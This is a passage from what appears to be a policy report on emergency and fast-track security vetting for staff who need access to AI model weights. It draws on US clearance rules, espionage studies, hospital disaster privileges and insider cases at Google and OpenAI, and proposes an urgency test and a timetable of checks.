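The letter does not show whether Payne had found any murderers. Criminal conduct was a ground for 63 of the 486 denials, but he did not say how many of those 63 people had held interim clearances, or whether any had misused them. The 165 cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate either. The agency had made about 200,000 interim decisions in three years, but many of those cases had not reached a final decision because of a national backlog of more than 700,000 investigations. ClearanceJobs (2018) compared the 165 with 2.5 million investigations in a year, which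 makes the risk look misleadingly small because that total includes many people who never held an interim clearance. The same article reported Payne's later testimony that 58,000 contractor staff held interim clearances at the time, and had done so for between six months and two years.

These numbers come from defence contractors, so they are weak evidence of how many applicants to an AI developer would lie. Lies should get through in a similar way, though, and the developer may be in a worse position because an applicant who lies to a private employer mostly risks losing the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime.

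Payne's figures also suggest that ordering a credit report before a quick decision would be a cheap improvement. Financial problems were a ground for 378 of the 486 denials. They were also the most common issue in ClearanceJobs Blog's *Top Issues in 2017 for Security Clearance Denials*, appearing in 1,497 of 2,054 appeals. A credit report reveals many such problems within days, yet neither Henderson nor Miller lists one among the requirements for an interim Secret clearance. The benefit is uncertain because Payne did not say how many of the 151 people had hidden debts, but a developer that may lawfully order the report has little reason to postpone it.

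Foreign influence, by contrast, was a ground for only 33 of the 486 denials. That may mean few applicants had dangerous foreign ties, or that investigators find debts more easily than such ties. A foreign agent without money problems would not appear in either list.

### Why quick decisions turn more people away

In 2011, Henderson estimated that officials declined 20 to 30 per cent of interim clearances but denied only about 1 per cent of final ones. These are one specialist's estimates, and Payne's letter contains no comparable rate for later years. Still, the difference is large enough to need explaining, since it seems odd for officials to be stricter when they know less.

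Suppose that 1,000 people apply. Officials decline interim clearance for 25 per cent of them, or 250 people, and later deny final clearance to 1 per cent, or 10 people. Even if all 10 were among the 250, the quick decision delayed 240 people who then passed the full one.

The real number of mistaken refusals is probably lower. Henderson notes that many employers withdraw job offers when officials decline interim clearance. Some of those applicants presumably never reach a final decision, so the 1 per cent figure leaves out people who might have failed.

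Officials have reason to be strict when they decide quickly. If an applicant admits that she fell behind on a loan four years ago, a full investigation could establish that she lost her job, repaid the money and has been careful since. The official making the quick decision has only the admission, and can avoid the risk by saying no. Sean Bigley, a former investigator and lawyer, explained in ClearanceJobs that an interim refusal means only that officials lacked enough information to feel confident, and that many people who receive one are eventually cleared. Usually only one person reviews the file, according to Henderson, and the applicant has no right to appeal or to hear the reasons.

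Another applicant who owes three times as much but leaves the debt off the form gets her interim clearance if nobody orders a credit report. A quick decision can therefore be harsher than a full one on problems that the quick checks reveal, while offering almost no protection against the ones they miss.

The 2017 figures fit this pattern. Of the 486 people who finally failed, the quick decision had already stopped 321, or about two-thirds. The other 165 got an interim clearance first. Of these, 151 later failed because of concealment and only 14 for some other reason.

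A developer that copies this process will also teach its staff that honest answers count against them. It could lessen this problem by letting applicants attach evidence, such as a letter showing that they repaid a loan, and by asking a follow-up question before refusing anyone. Henderson gives applicants similar advice, because the government's forms don't always have a place for the facts that would help them. Even a fast track has time for a ten-minute phone call about an old debt.

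### Spies who had already passed

Full vetting looks valuable because people conceal things, but people can also pass every check and betray their employer later. The main studies of such betrayals come from PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre for personnel security, and cover people who spied on the US government.

*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) draws on files on 173 people. The Washington Times (2008) reported Herbig's findings on the 11 most recent cases. Nine of the 11 had held security clearances, and three of them had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied. The other six may have applied honestly and started spying later, or may have told lies that nobody has discovered. Herbig cautioned that 11 cases were too few to establish a trend.

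Full vetting could have found the problem with the three who lied, but missed it. There may have been nothing to find in anyone who turned later. Six of the 11 also had foreign relatives, close friends or business connections. A check of foreign ties might have flagged them, but it would also have flagged a great many honest people.

A later study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 people, 67 of whom began spying after 1989. Of these, 60 per cent volunteered and 40 per cent were recruited. Volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, and before then a volunteer may have no foreign contact for an investigator to discover. Money was a motive for 28 per cent of the group and divided loyalties for 22 per cent. Disgruntlement and a wish to please somebody were slightly less common. Checks on an applicant cannot detect disgruntlement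 caused by something that happens at work years later.

Neither study measures how many spies full vetting stops. Herbig's files don't include spies nobody identified, or people who would have spied if an investigator hadn't turned them away. The nine cleared spies are therefore poor evidence that clearances don't work. They do show that a developer shouldn't remove every restriction on the engineer just because her seven weeks are up.

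The studies also apply imperfectly to AI developers. A growing share of the people in Herbig's later group never held a clearance, and some were contractors or had jobs unrelated to espionage. Commercial theft may also attract people with other motives. Two recent cases at AI companies are more relevant, though neither involved a theft of weights.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 to study and worked for several technology companies before joining Google in 2019. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. The files dealt with Google's chips and the software that runs its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the trial evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages.

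In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. If he is the Google engineer whom Lyons accused of stealing AI secrets for China, the accusation goes further than his remaining convictions.

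Probably no check in 2019 could have warned Google about Ding. The uploads began about three years after he joined, and the published evidence does not show that he was planning them when he applied. His previous employers might have known something, but no warning from them has been made public. A review of foreign ties would have found that he was a Chinese engineer who had spent nine years in the United States, which is also true of many people who never steal anything.

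Later checks had a better chance of finding a problem. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the prosecutors' account. Some months after he began copying files, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He didn't tell Google about either. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

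A rule that staff must report outside work would have forced Ding to lie, though it might not have stopped him. A search of Chinese company records in 2023 might have turned up Zhisuan. Continuous vetting that covered such records could have prompted questions while he was still employed, but they could easily have come too late. The uploads lasted less than a year, so even a developer that rechecked its most sensitive staff every 13 months, as the SL5 draft proposes, could have missed the whole period. An alarm on large transfers to personal accounts would have been a more direct defence, because it would not have depended on knowing why he was copying the files.

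### The recording device at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is at an early stage, and what follows is largely alleged. Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company found a small recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Reuters' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026). The FBI alleges that he installed it about two days earlier. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and he is charged with intercepting oral communications.

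OpenAI has said it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not allege spying, as The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* points out, although prosecutors have said more serious charges may follow. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing *Fortune*, reports that Alfozan had not said whether he was guilty and that his lawyers stressed he had lived in the United States for 15 years.

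A check of foreign ties might have helped here, if the prosecutors are right. They say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, so some of that contact may have come before OpenAI hired him. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that this person repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia.

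Knowing a Saudi royal is not an offence, and a Saudi applicant could have an innocent reason for it. If Alfozan had declared the contact, a reviewer could have asked how the two knew each other and whether the royal had any interest in his work. OpenAI would have had little chance of discovering the contact if he hid it, since a private employer can't read an applicant's WhatsApp messages. No check before hiring could have found the most striking exchange, because it took place in May 2026, ten months after he joined. The royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan signalled his agreement.

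The other usual checks look less promising. A LinkedIn profile lists study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, and jobs at Meta and Microsoft. Reuters could not verify the profile, but if it is accurate, confirming his degrees and jobs would only have made him look like a strong candidate. Prosecutors say he had at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia, which an American credit report would not normally show. Reuters does not describe what checks OpenAI ran before it hired him.

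The clearer warnings, if the allegations are true, came from his behaviour at work. Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes security footage that placed him near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to use it. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. The Indian Express later reported that, according to a court filing, he had searched for which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, and someone would have had to notice them together, but OpenAI could have noticed them without knowing anything about his private life.

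Ding became a permanent US resident in 2021, before the uploads, and Alfozan in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. So neither was a foreign person under export law at the relevant time, and both would have passed a check of export status. A citizens-only rule would have kept both men out, which is a point in favour of exclusion, but it might not have kept Alfozan out for long, since he had a naturalisation interview on 6 November. The nine spies with clearances in Herbig's earlier study would presumably have met such a rule, because a US clearance requires citizenship.

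## Preparing for urgent requests and deciding which qualify

A developer can partly avoid trading depth for speed by doing slow checks, such as interviewing references, before an emergency. The checks take just as long, but they don't hold up an urgent response. Preparation also makes requests easier to judge, because a developer with a vetted expert on call has less reason to admit someone it barely knows.

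### Responders vetted in advance

A roster is a list of people who have passed the full checks for a particular system and agreed to come when it fails. One name is rarely enough. If each person can start within an hour on 70 per cent of evenings, and their absences are unrelated, a roster of one leaves nobody available on 30 per cent of evenings, a roster of two on 9 per cent, and a roster of three on just under 3 per cent. The real figures would be worse because holidays and network failures affect everybody at once, but the second and third names would still make a large difference.

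A longer roster only partly conflicts with the advice of some RAND interviewees, who wanted a few dozen people, at most, authorised to access weights. Responders need to be vetted in advance, but their accounts can stay switched off until they are called. The developer still has to pay for their vetting and keep it up to date, even if it never calls them.

The US Department of Energy oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Its order *Personnel Security* (2022), which covers staff and contractors, bars officials from processing clearances merely to build a pool of cleared employees or to anticipate unspecified classified work. The order doesn't explain the ban, but unused clearances cost money and increase the number of people whom a manager might casually let in. A developer can avoid both problems by vetting people in advance only for a specific task on a specific system, such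 as restoring a gateway's logging, and not just because they might be useful.

Some of the necessary expertise will be outside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how the US government could bring in technical experts during an AI crisis. Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. The Institute therefore recommends "zero-hour" arrangements, which keep experts on retainer, and framework contracts signed before a crisis. A framework contract takes several months or more to set up, but experts the Institute interviewed estimated that an agency can then place an order within weeks, or two months at most. That is still too slow for a request that needs an answer within hours. But a private developer doesn't have to follow federal purchasing rules, so it can agree a response time in hours with an incident-response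 firm, which investigates and repairs security breaches.

A retainer guarantees that the firm will send someone, but the contract should also name the people it will send, require them to pass the developer's own checks beforehand, and forbid substitutes who have not passed them. The firm may still be short of specialists when the developer needs them, because it has other clients. If attackers hit several AI companies through the same software, all of them may call the same few people. The Institute for Law & AI expects the government to face a similar shortage, because organisations may refuse to lend their experts in a crisis when they need those experts themselves. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on a retained firm for a system that nobody inside the company can repair.

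### Accepting another organisation's vetting

The developer may also be able to use checks that someone else has already completed, as US agencies do under a policy called reciprocity. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's archived 2005 *Checklist of Exceptions*, an agency taking on someone with a current clearance can't ask for a new questionnaire, review the old questionnaire or investigation, or start new checks.

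The new agency may make an exception and review the clearance if it is only interim, if the investigation is out of date, or if there is substantial information that the person may not meet the standard. For the most sensitive programmes, it may also review the clearance if the first agency granted it with a waiver or a condition.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center gives no reason for leaving out interim clearances. A likely reason is that a second agency would be relying on the applicant's own unverified answers and might not learn if the investigation later found problems. Under automatic acceptance, the 151 contractor staff in Payne's letter who had hidden problems could have taken their interim clearances to other agencies before anyone found out. An AI developer has the same reason to refuse even a reputable partner's provisional vetting.

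Lapsed vetting can be worth accepting if somebody checks what may have changed. The Department of Energy restores a clearance that ended less than 24 months ago for innocent administrative reasons if the investigation behind it is less than seven years old. The person completes the questionnaire again and takes a drug test, and officials search the national security databases for new problems, but they do not repeat the whole investigation. A developer could do much the same for a former engineer who returns to help with an old system.

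Whether a developer can rely on another organisation's checks depends on what they covered. A government clearance is a judgement about whether someone can be trusted with government secrets. The investigator may never have asked whether the applicant has a financial interest in a rival AI company, so the developer would have to ask that itself. The developer should also get confirmation directly from the organisation that did the vetting, and a promise to report any later concerns. Even then, if the first investigator missed a secret payment from abroad, everyone who relies on that investigation misses it too.

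In the invented case, the engineer's former employer supplied the gateway and may have vetted her before she worked on it. If the developer had compared the supplier's checks with its own when it bought the gateway, a phone call on Friday might have settled several of the missing items. Otherwise, the developer would have to work out during the emergency what the supplier's "full background check" had included.

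### The help promised in NSPM-11

The US government may eventually offer AI companies some help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, mainly covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, but two of its provisions relate to urgent access.

Section 4(c) directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting. Section 5(b) directs the head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members would be outside experts who help federal agencies when needed. Both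 provisions had a 120-day deadline, which fell on 3 October 2026.

Officials could meet either deadline without vetting anyone. A partnership that only shared intelligence about hackers would satisfy section 4(c), and section 5(b) requires them only to start. A week after the signing, the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the memorandum does not explain how the government will create the reserve. The firm also wondered whether companies would come to feel they had to take part to get government business.

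By mid-November, the government appears to have made no public announcement that the reserve existed. OPM's visible effort has gone into hiring. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that OPM's two-year Tech Force programme had brought in about 500 engineers. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes a branch of the programme, called War Force, that recruits software engineers for the Pentagon. These programmes fill government jobs, whereas a reserve would call on people who normally work elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI warned in *US Tech Force* that slow security clearances would probably delay even the Tech Force. A reserve would face the same delays unless the government vetted its members before it needed them.

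In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI proposed a corps of experts with clearances already in place, regular joint exercises, and job protection like that of military reservists. It suggested the Department of Energy as one possible home, but the Department's rule against clearing people merely to create a pool could be an obstacle unless each reservist had a defined task. The Institute also favours greater use of interim clearances in a crisis. These would be quicker to arrange than a corps, but the vetting would be much less thorough.

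For an AI developer, the vetting help would be more useful than the reserve. Even a short answer from an agency with access to federal records could fill a gap in a fast check. The reserve would send experts from companies to the government, so in a crisis that affected both, the government might already have called on the best person on a developer's roster.

### A test for urgency

Some requests will still concern people whom nobody has vetted in time. The Department of Energy's rules for temporary access offer a test that a developer can adapt. They appear in full in the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory's *DOE O 472.2A, Personnel Security Site Compliance Plan* (2023), from a laboratory that Stanford University runs for the Department. Each request must include a detailed justification that explains why both of these conditions hold:

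1. An operation or project essential to one of the Department's programmes will suffer serious delay or interference unless the person gets access before normal processing ends.
2. The Department cannot obtain the services of a qualified person who already has the necessary clearance.

The Department has since amended the order, so the current wording may differ. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Security Clearances* (2025) cites the amended version as "Chg. 1".

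Requiring both conditions makes the test much harder to pass. Most managers can describe their project as essential, and many can show that a vacancy is delaying it. They must also show that they looked for someone with clearance and found no one. An AI developer could ask for the names of the people the manager called and what each one said. Knowing the system best would not be enough to qualify a candidate if a vetted colleague knows it well enough.

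The first condition should be stricter for companies. Read literally, it would cover almost any product launch, since a launch is essential to the business and delay is costly. A developer should also ask what harm will happen before the checks could finish at top priority, and whether the company could prevent that harm by changing its own plans. These questions distinguish a company facing an intruder, who could do harm before a reference interview takes place, from a marketing department that can wait for one.

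Under the Department's rules, nobody may request temporary access for themselves. The person's management must make the request, and the federal head of the relevant office must approve it in writing. This makes it harder for a dishonest employee to get access by inventing an emergency. It also makes a manager accountable for the claim that the need is real. Managers have their own deadlines, so a developer should give the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the request.

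The Department of Energy also tries to stop people from using urgency to avoid normal processing. Officials may not process a clearance merely for someone's convenience or expedience. A person with a lower clearance can temporarily see more sensitive information, but only for a need the Department does not expect to recur. A developer should likewise refuse a request whose real purpose is to skip the queue, and if a team reports the same emergency every month, it needs another vetted employee.

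Federal procurement law lets agencies skip full competition when a purchase is urgent, but not when the urgency comes from their own failure to plan. A developer shouldn't copy that rule exactly. If the weights are exposed because nobody kept a roster, refusing the only available expert would leave them exposed and penalize people who weren't at fault. The developer should judge the request on the current danger and deal separately with the manager who neglected the roster.

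Urgency can also justify an exception to the eligibility rules. Only US citizens can hold the Department's clearances, but the Department can grant limited access to a foreigner whose unusual expertise it urgently needs when no qualified and eligible citizen is available. The urgency doesn't make the checks any lighter. She still has to undergo a background investigation, and she can see only what the government could release to her own country. This approach may suit AI developers, many of whose specialists are foreign, for work that the law allows those specialists to do.

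### A looser test for dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins work under a more permissive test. Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the government to approve each person's access to these materials after a security risk assessment, which is mainly a search for legally disqualifying facts, such as certain criminal convictions. The official responsible for the laboratory's compliance can ask the government in writing to expedite the assessment, but must show good cause. The rule's examples of good cause include a public health or agricultural emergency, national security, and a short visit by a prominent researcher.

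The last example would usually fail the Department of Energy's test, because cancelling a visit seldom puts an essential operation at risk and somebody else can often do the work. An expedited assessment for pathogens is still complete, and the visitor can't handle the material until the government approves her. The Department of Energy lets people in while their investigation continues, so it has more reason to demand proof of need.

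An AI developer could use both tests. A manager might need only a sensible reason to have a case moved to the front of the queue, such as an evaluator visiting the country for a fortnight, but should have to meet the two conditions to postpone checks. Using one form for both kinds of request would probably make it too hard to move a case forward or too easy to postpone checks.

### Whether the highest tier should have a fast track

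A developer may decide that nobody should ever get control of the weights or their safeguards before her checks are complete, whatever the emergency.

One reason for a ban is that the developer can't undo the worst mistake, and another is that an enemy can create the emergency. A foreign intelligence service that has placed an agent among a developer's latest recruits might attack the one system she is known to understand, then wait for her manager to request access for her. Neither condition in the Department of Energy's test would stop this, because the emergency would be real and the vetted experts might be busy. An absolute rule would stop it, and a tired security officer wouldn't have to argue with senior managers during an emergency.

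US nuclear power offers a possible precedent, although the public evidence is incomplete. Before 2001, plants could give workers temporary unescorted access while part of their background investigation was outstanding. By some accounts, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended this practice after the attacks of 11 September. It certainly tightened the rules. It ordered stricter site access in February 2002 and, in January 2003, further measures on how plants authorise access. In the public part of the 2003 order, the Commission justified those measures by citing the threat since the attacks, but it withheld the details for security reasons. The order therefore doesn't show whether workers with temporary access had caused any harm, or whether the Commission decided that the risk was no longer acceptable.

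A complete ban on temporary unescorted access would still have let outsiders into the plants with an escort. A repair technician can do much of her job that way. An escort is less useful beside an engineer at a keyboard, who may need only a few seconds to start a data transfer that the escort does not understand.

The Department of Energy, by contrast, allows temporary access at its own sites even at the Top Secret and Q levels, according to the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory's copy of the rules. Q authorisation covers the category of plutonium, enriched uranium and similar material that needs the most protection. But the offices that control certain special programmes, including some for nuclear weapons information and codes, can refuse anyone whose clearance is only temporary.

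The best argument for keeping a fast track at the highest level of access is that emergencies there, such as the broken gateway, are also the most dangerous to leave alone. A ban may fail in practice too, because staff who believe they are about to lose the model could lend the new engineer a colleague's password, and the log would then record the wrong person.

The harm done by banning provisional access to weights and safeguards depends on how many vetted experts a developer can reach. A developer with three or four for each critical system can adopt the ban and will rarely regret it. A small developer with only one expert would probably break the ban in its first serious crisis, so it should keep a narrow route for supervised repairs until it has vetted more people. In either case, the new engineer does not need to be able to copy the whole model by herself, because no ordinary repair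 requires it.

### Four requests judged by the test

**A live intrusion.** Security staff find an intruder moving towards the servers that hold the model weights, and want help from an investigator who has passed only basic checks. The harm is immediate and the developer can't postpone it, so the request easily meets the first condition once someone other than the requester confirms that the intrusion is real. It meets the second if neither the roster nor the retained firm can supply anyone in time. The request then qualifies, and the developer can start the shorter checks for emergency access.

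However, she may qualify for less access than her manager wants. An investigator tracing the intruder needs the logs and perhaps a copy of an infected machine, but probably not the weights. The request for the engineer in the Friday case fails the second condition if a vetted colleague can safely type what she dictates. If no colleague can, the request passes, though the developer could still take the servers offline.

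A release deadline should not normally qualify a request for fast-track vetting. Suppose a product team wants an evaluator to start testing an unreleased model on Thursday because the launch is on Tuesday. The developer chose that launch date and can change it, though the evaluator's case can still move to the front of the queue. Launching without her would mean less testing, which is a serious concern, but it is a reason to move the launch. The answer changes if the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using against customers. Delay then does harm that the developer can't prevent by changing the date, and the decision depends on whether an evaluator who is already vetted is available.

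**A new hire's start date.** An engineer is due to start on Monday, and her manager doesn't want to pay her to sit idle for seven weeks. The test should screen out this request because it is a matter of convenience. She can start on Monday with whatever access her finished checks support, as many federal employees do, and get the rest later. But both conditions may hold if she is replacing someone who left without warning and was the only person who could maintain a critical system. In making that case, the manager would also be admitting that the company had let the system depend on one employee.

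A government review of a model before its release is usually not an emergency if the developer prepares for it. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window for such reviews. A typical full investigation of reviewers takes far longer than that, but the developer knows months ahead that it will release a model. It can ask the agency to name its reviewers early, and it can accept their existing vetting if that vetting is complete, recent and deep enough.

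If the agency sends someone with an interim clearance, the developer should ask for a colleague with a final one. It should also confirm the reviewer's identity through someone it already knows at the agency, because an impostor could easily claim to be an official in a hurry. But a review prompted by a sudden threat to public safety could qualify for fast-track vetting if the agency has nobody fully vetted who understands the model. The developer's lawyers would handle a court order or a statutory power to inspect, since a company's urgency test can't override a legal duty to admit someone.

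## Granting emergency access step by step

Once a request passes the urgency test, the developer has to decide which checks to finish before the engineer touches the gateway, and what to do if a later check goes badly. US agencies have a written procedure for this. *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), Security Executive Agent Directive 8 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets policy for the whole executive branch on giving people classified information or sensitive posts before their vetting is complete. The Department of Energy's personnel security order applies the directive, and the copy kept by SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory shows the procedure in detail.

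### From the request to the written notice

For a newcomer, the Department's procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The person's manager submits the approved written request, either together with an application for the ordinary clearance or after it.
2. The personnel security office sends the case to the investigating agency and has the full investigation expedited.
3. An official reads the questionnaire and any existing file. If they contain any information of security concern, the office refuses temporary access and the case returns to normal processing.
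4. Officials confirm citizenship and complete the minimum record checks for the level of access.
5. If the results are favourable, the office approves the request and puts its reasons in the person's file.
6. The office tells the person in writing that her access depends on the rest of the investigation, and that it may cancel the access whenever a concern arises.

A developer should copy the second step unchanged. If it lets the engineer in on Friday but waits until Monday to order the remaining checks, everybody may be too busy by then to order them.

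The third step needs more adaptation, because "any information of security concern" covers a great deal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* (1998), for example, a close relative who was a citizen of another country could raise a concern. An adjudicator with a full file could then consider whether a foreign power was able to exploit that relative, and often dismiss the concern. The Department of Energy now applies SEAD-4, which replaced the older standards in 2017, but a fast-track reviewer still has no time for that enquiry. A developer that used the 1998 list and refused access whenever a concern arose would turn away many of its foreign-born engineers for having parents abroad.

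Fast-track vetting would do better to stop only for a concern that cannot be resolved in the time available. Somebody other than the requesting manager should judge whether an explanation is good enough, and should refuse access if still unsure after a follow-up call. This is riskier than the Department's rule, which leaves a tired official no room for argument.

Cancelling temporary access is deliberately easy. The person cannot appeal, but the Department still decides on her ordinary clearance when the investigation is complete. Her employer must make sure that she loses access.

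In urgent cases, the Department's security office can also tell an employer by phone that it has granted a clearance and confirm this in writing later. A developer can do the same outside office hours, provided that the person taking the call knows the approver's voice or calls back on a known number.

### The minimum checks

For temporary access at the Secret level, officials must review the completed questionnaire, verify citizenship and get a favourable result from an FBI fingerprint check. Top Secret also requires an FBI name check, which looks for the person in the bureau's own files, and a search of the National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use to share records such as arrest warrants. Q authorisation, for the most sensitive nuclear material, has the same minimum requirements as Top Secret.

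These minimums leave the same gaps as other quick decisions. Even at the Top Secret level, the Department's list omits the credit report that older accounts of interim clearances include.

The requirements used to be lighter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary eligibility for access at the confidential and secret levels* (1998), an agency could grant temporary access once it had received a completed questionnaire, reviewed it favourably and requested expedited record checks, without waiting for any results. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary eligibility for access at the top secret levels* (1998) set a similar minimum for people who had already passed a lesser investigation.

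In 2020, ODNI rescinded the *Investigative Standards for Temporary Eligibility for Access*, on which both texts appear to be based, but the texts were still in the Code well after that. Anyone who designs a fast track from the Code alone could therefore copy a procedure that grants access based largely on what applicants say about themselves.

The US Department of the Navy's *Temporary Access (Interim Clearance)* once allowed interim Top Secret access only for people who already had Secret or Confidential eligibility, or a favourable search of federal records. It also required a favourable review of their questionnaire. Nobody could go straight from no vetting to the highest level. An AI developer could apply the same principle by finishing the checks for ordinary research access within a new engineer's first week, even if the checks for handling model weights take two months. Fewer checks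 would then remain if it urgently needed the engineer to handle weights.

### Newcomers, step-ups and one-time access

The procedure described so far is for people whose clearances are pending. The Department has two other routes, one for people who already hold a lower clearance and one for people whose expertise it needs briefly.

| | Temporary access for a newcomer | Temporary step up | One-time access |
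|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Someone whose clearance is pending | Someone who holds a lower clearance | A US citizen with specialised expertise, or one who must be told something in the national interest |
| What it covers | Information at the level requested | Named information, one level up | Named information for one national security need |
| Longest duration | No fixed number of days | 180 days | One year |
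| Main safeguard | The full investigation is under way | A fully cleared supervisor | A briefing, a non-disclosure agreement and, normally, no access to classified computer systems |
| What follows | A decision on the clearance | Return to the lower level | A debriefing, with no credit towards a clearance |

**The step up** would suit a researcher whom the developer has vetted to query an unreleased model, but who now needs to examine the weights servers' logs. Under the Department's rules, the request must say which information she will see, for how long and why the need is urgent. The security office must believe that the emergency is real, that routine processing would harm the work, and that the manager isn't trying to avoid that processing. It must also have no information suggesting that the access would be dangerous. If all these conditions are met, the office must approve the request.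 Otherwise, it must explain its refusal. The supervisor becomes responsible for the information.

These conditions are tighter than the ones for a newcomer, even though officials know more about the person stepping up. This is probably because the newcomer's investigation will eventually reach the level of her access, while the other person may never be investigated at that level. That reasoning makes sense over six months, but much less on the first night, when officials know less about the newcomer. A developer should therefore place the same limits on newcomers as on people stepping up, including a named system, a fully vetted supervisor and an end date.

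**One-time access** has its own checks. For Secret information, officials corroborate personal details such as the person's current job and police record, then search the government's clearance databases and the National Crime Information Center. For Top Secret, they also look into the person's foreign contacts, relatives and travel, run an FBI name check and search intelligence records. Officials may therefore examine a visiting expert's foreign ties more closely than those of an employee with temporary access, because the employee's minimum checks rely on what she declared. The one-time checks do not include fingerprints.

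A developer that calls in an outside specialist for one evening should first ask who she works for and who else pays her. If she will only read logs under supervision, those answers matter more than her credit history.

"One-time access" does not always mean the same thing. In a government training course, USALearning uses the term for access to information one level above a person's clearance for a short project, course or visit. The person must then wait 365 days before getting one-time access again. This is closer to the Department of Energy's step up, so a developer that borrows any of these terms should define them in its own policy.

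One-time access is not necessarily quick, either. The Department of the Air Force (2026) wants requests for retired generals and other former senior officials submitted at least 21 business days before they need access. ClearanceJobs relayed a report of a much faster process at DIUx, a Pentagon unit set up to work with technology firms, which used a "24-hour clearance" to bring commercial experts into a single classified activity. That would be fast enough for many AI incidents, but ClearanceJobs repeatedly asked DIUx which rule allowed it and never found out.

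Even the route for newcomers is slow for an emergency like a broken gateway, because preliminary decisions on high-risk federal posts typically take weeks. Hospitals have more experience granting strangers access within an hour.

### Disaster privileges in hospitals

After an earthquake or a large train crash, doctors unknown to a hospital may offer to help. A hospital normally spends weeks checking a doctor's training and record before she can treat patients. It can grant her temporary permission, known as disaster privileges, if it has activated its emergency plan and its own staff cannot meet patients' needs.

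The best-known US rule comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. For much of the 2010s, it required a volunteer to show government photo identification and one other proof, such as a licence, a badge from another hospital or membership of a recognised disaster team. A staff member who knew her could also vouch for her. The hospital then had to oversee her work and decide within 72 hours whether she should continue. It also had to verify her licence with the issuing body as soon as the disaster was under control or within 72 hours of her arrival, whichever came first. If it could not reach that body in time, it had to record why and keep trying. The Joint Commission has since revised its emergency standards, so a hospital should check the current text.

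An AI developer can likewise confirm identity at once, supervise the work, and set an early deadline for the most important check, but it can't use the same kind of check. A licence shows that the volunteer is a qualified doctor, and a state board can often confirm it in minutes, but no register shows whether an engineer will copy the developer's weights. The developer may be quite sure that she is competent, since she built the gateway, and still know little about whether she is honest. Seventy-two hours is therefore a reasonable deadline for a second decision about her, but a favourable decision would be weak evidence that she is safe.

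### A timetable for the gateway emergency

The timetable below, written for the invented case, combines the Department of Energy's steps with the early deadline used in hospitals. It is not an existing standard. The times are judgements, and no AI developer is known to have tested them.

Suppose two vetted colleagues have tried and failed to repair the gateway, and the retained incident-response firm cannot send anyone until Sunday. At 7 p.m. on Friday, the manager of the gateway team asks the developer to give the new engineer control of it. The developer takes the weights servers offline while it considers the request. It could not keep them offline for seven weeks, but it can probably do so for an hour. The weights are not exposed during that time, so nobody has to rush the first checks.

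| Deadline | What the developer checks | Who signs | What stops access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The emergency, identity, export status, a short questionnaire, the cause of the fault | Head of security and a senior executive from another part of the company | Doubt about identity, a missing export licence or an unresolved concern |
| 24 hours | A former manager at the supplier, credit and court records, company registers, the log of her work | A reviewer who took no part in Friday's decision | A false answer, or an action in the log that she cannot explain |
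| 72 hours | Past jobs and degrees, two references, an interview about money and foreign ties | Head of security, as a fresh decision | A missing check without a written reason |
| 30 days | Full financial and foreign-ties reviews, remaining references | The person who normally adjudicates such cases | The date itself, unless both original signers approve a new request |

#### The first hour

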